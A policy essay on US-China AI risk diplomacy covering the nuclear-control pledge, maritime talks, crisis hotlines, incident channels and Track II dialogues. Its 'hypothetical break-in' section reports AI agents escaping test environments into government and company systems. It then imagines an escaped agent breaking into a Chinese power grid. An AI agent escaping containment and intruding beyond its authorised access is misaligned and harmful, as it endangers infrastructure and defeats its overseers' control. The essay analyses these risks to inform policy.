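MacCarthy and Schonander defend the nuclear pledge by arguing that neither country made its policy depend on the other's, so there was no bargain to verify. In their view, each country thought human control was wise and said so. This is a good answer to the charge that China would cheat, but it also implies that the pledge changed very little. The pledge's main benefit may be reassurance, since Shanahan warns that a country could destabilise a crisis merely by seeming to hand nuclear decisions to machines.

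A 2015 agreement that one side had stronger reasons to break did worse. Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal commercial secrets. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on a government's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

### The maritime precedent

American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take the agreement as a model for AI. Under their proposal, the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents. They believe such arrangements survive when meetings are regular, the subject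 is narrow and both countries see some value in taking part.

The maritime talks had these advantages and still broke down. They did not prevent a collision in 2001 between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan, in which the Chinese pilot died. Beijing suspended them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. VOV World reported that they resumed in Honolulu, more than two years after the previous round in December 2021. An accident near Taiwan would have been especially dangerous during that gap. Officers from both countries later met in the Chinese port of Qingdao, according to the South China Morning Post.

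The record shows that this kind of dialogue can recover after a political crisis, but not that it will be available during one. Nobody knows how many collisions it prevented.

Emergency calls have a similar weakness. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for crises. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

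*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* provisionally recommends putting the AI channel in civilian agencies, because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military channels. This may help a little, but civilian status is not much protection. Kimmel notes that in 2022 Beijing also suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement.

### A hypothetical break-in

AI agents have already left their test environments. EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. Xiao describes another OpenAI agent that reportedly got into systems at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and says an open-source Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it. Neither agent broke into Chinese systems, but the following hypothetical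 case, in which an agent does, shows what an incident channel could do.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's ability to find security flaws. The agent gets onto the internet and uses rented servers in Singapore to break into a Chinese electricity company's network. The company's engineers see an unknown user trying commands on the software that controls substations, but they can't tell whether the cause is an accident, a criminal or the US military.

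In the best outcome, the American company notices the escape, shuts the agent down and tells its government. An American official then calls a designated contact in Beijing and says that a private test went wrong, that no government agency ordered the intrusion and that the agent stopped at 2:40. The official also gives the addresses of the servers and a list of the machines the agent entered, and asks the Chinese to report any activity after that time.

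Beijing's engineers can quickly check part of this by comparing the addresses and times with their own records and seeing whether the intrusion stopped. They can't confirm that it was a test, that no other copy of the agent is running or that the company kept none of the data. An American intelligence agency with something to hide could send the same message. Even so, the call gives China a reason to wait a few hours before retaliating, and the explanation becomes more believable if the intrusion ends at the stated time.

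This could fail in several ways. The company might not notice, or its lawyers might spend half a day deciding what to admit. Washington might judge the event too small to report, since the governments have not publicly agreed on a threshold. The call might reach an office with no authority over the power grid, or nobody might answer, as in 2023. American officials might also withhold details of how the agent got in, because the same method would work against American power companies.

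Under the provisional recommendations, the two governments would use some other channel for clearly hostile attacks by a state. That is reasonable in principle, but in the first hour neither government knows which kind of event it is facing, and the main reason for the call is to find out.

The case becomes harder if the agent runs on a Chinese open-source model and breaks into an American hospital. Anyone could have downloaded and altered the model, so Beijing might have no idea who was responsible. A model may also be used by a country other than the one that built it. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A channel would be of little help in such a case, because the government on the other end would be a suspect.

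Xiao recommends starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller system later. This would help more with unanswered calls than with lying. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency, which is close to Simon's case for regular meetings.

### Do unofficial talks move governments?

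Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track II talks both in government and since leaving it. The doubt is understandable, because people without authority can agree on almost anything. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is a good test, since it is one of the longest-running on AI. Xiao and colleagues report that it held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026. The participants have published project reports and three reports on AI terminology.

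Participants in the dialogue make fairly modest claims for it. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, told the Brookings podcast that it lets experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He said officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion themselves. Xiao, his Chinese counterpart, credits such talks with reducing misunderstanding. Hass said progress had been uneven and some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing.

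The public record shows that the dialogue survived very bad years in US–China relations and produced written definitions. There is no public evidence that it changed a government decision. Even the nuclear pledge, the most plausible example, matched existing American policy. Kimmel cites a count of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, so even an idea that clearly came from outside government would be hard to trace to this dialogue.

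The Geneva meeting suggests that the Track II dialogue had limited influence. Just before the meeting, a Brookings commentary expressed hope that the official and unofficial talks would inform one another. The dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, yet the governments arrived with different ideas of what they were there to discuss. In November 2026, after three reports on terminology, they still had to settle what counted as a major AI risk.

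A government that borrowed an idea from an unofficial meeting would have little reason to disclose it, so the talks could influence policy without leaving public evidence. Better evidence of influence would be an official text that used one of the dialogue's definitions, or a negotiator who said where a proposal came from.

A small survey by Kimmel is another reason for caution. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in Track II work or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials thought official talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two of them, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. A survey of thirteen people drawn largely from one man's contacts isn't conclusive, but the gap suggests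 that agreement among experts may be a poor guide to what governments will accept.
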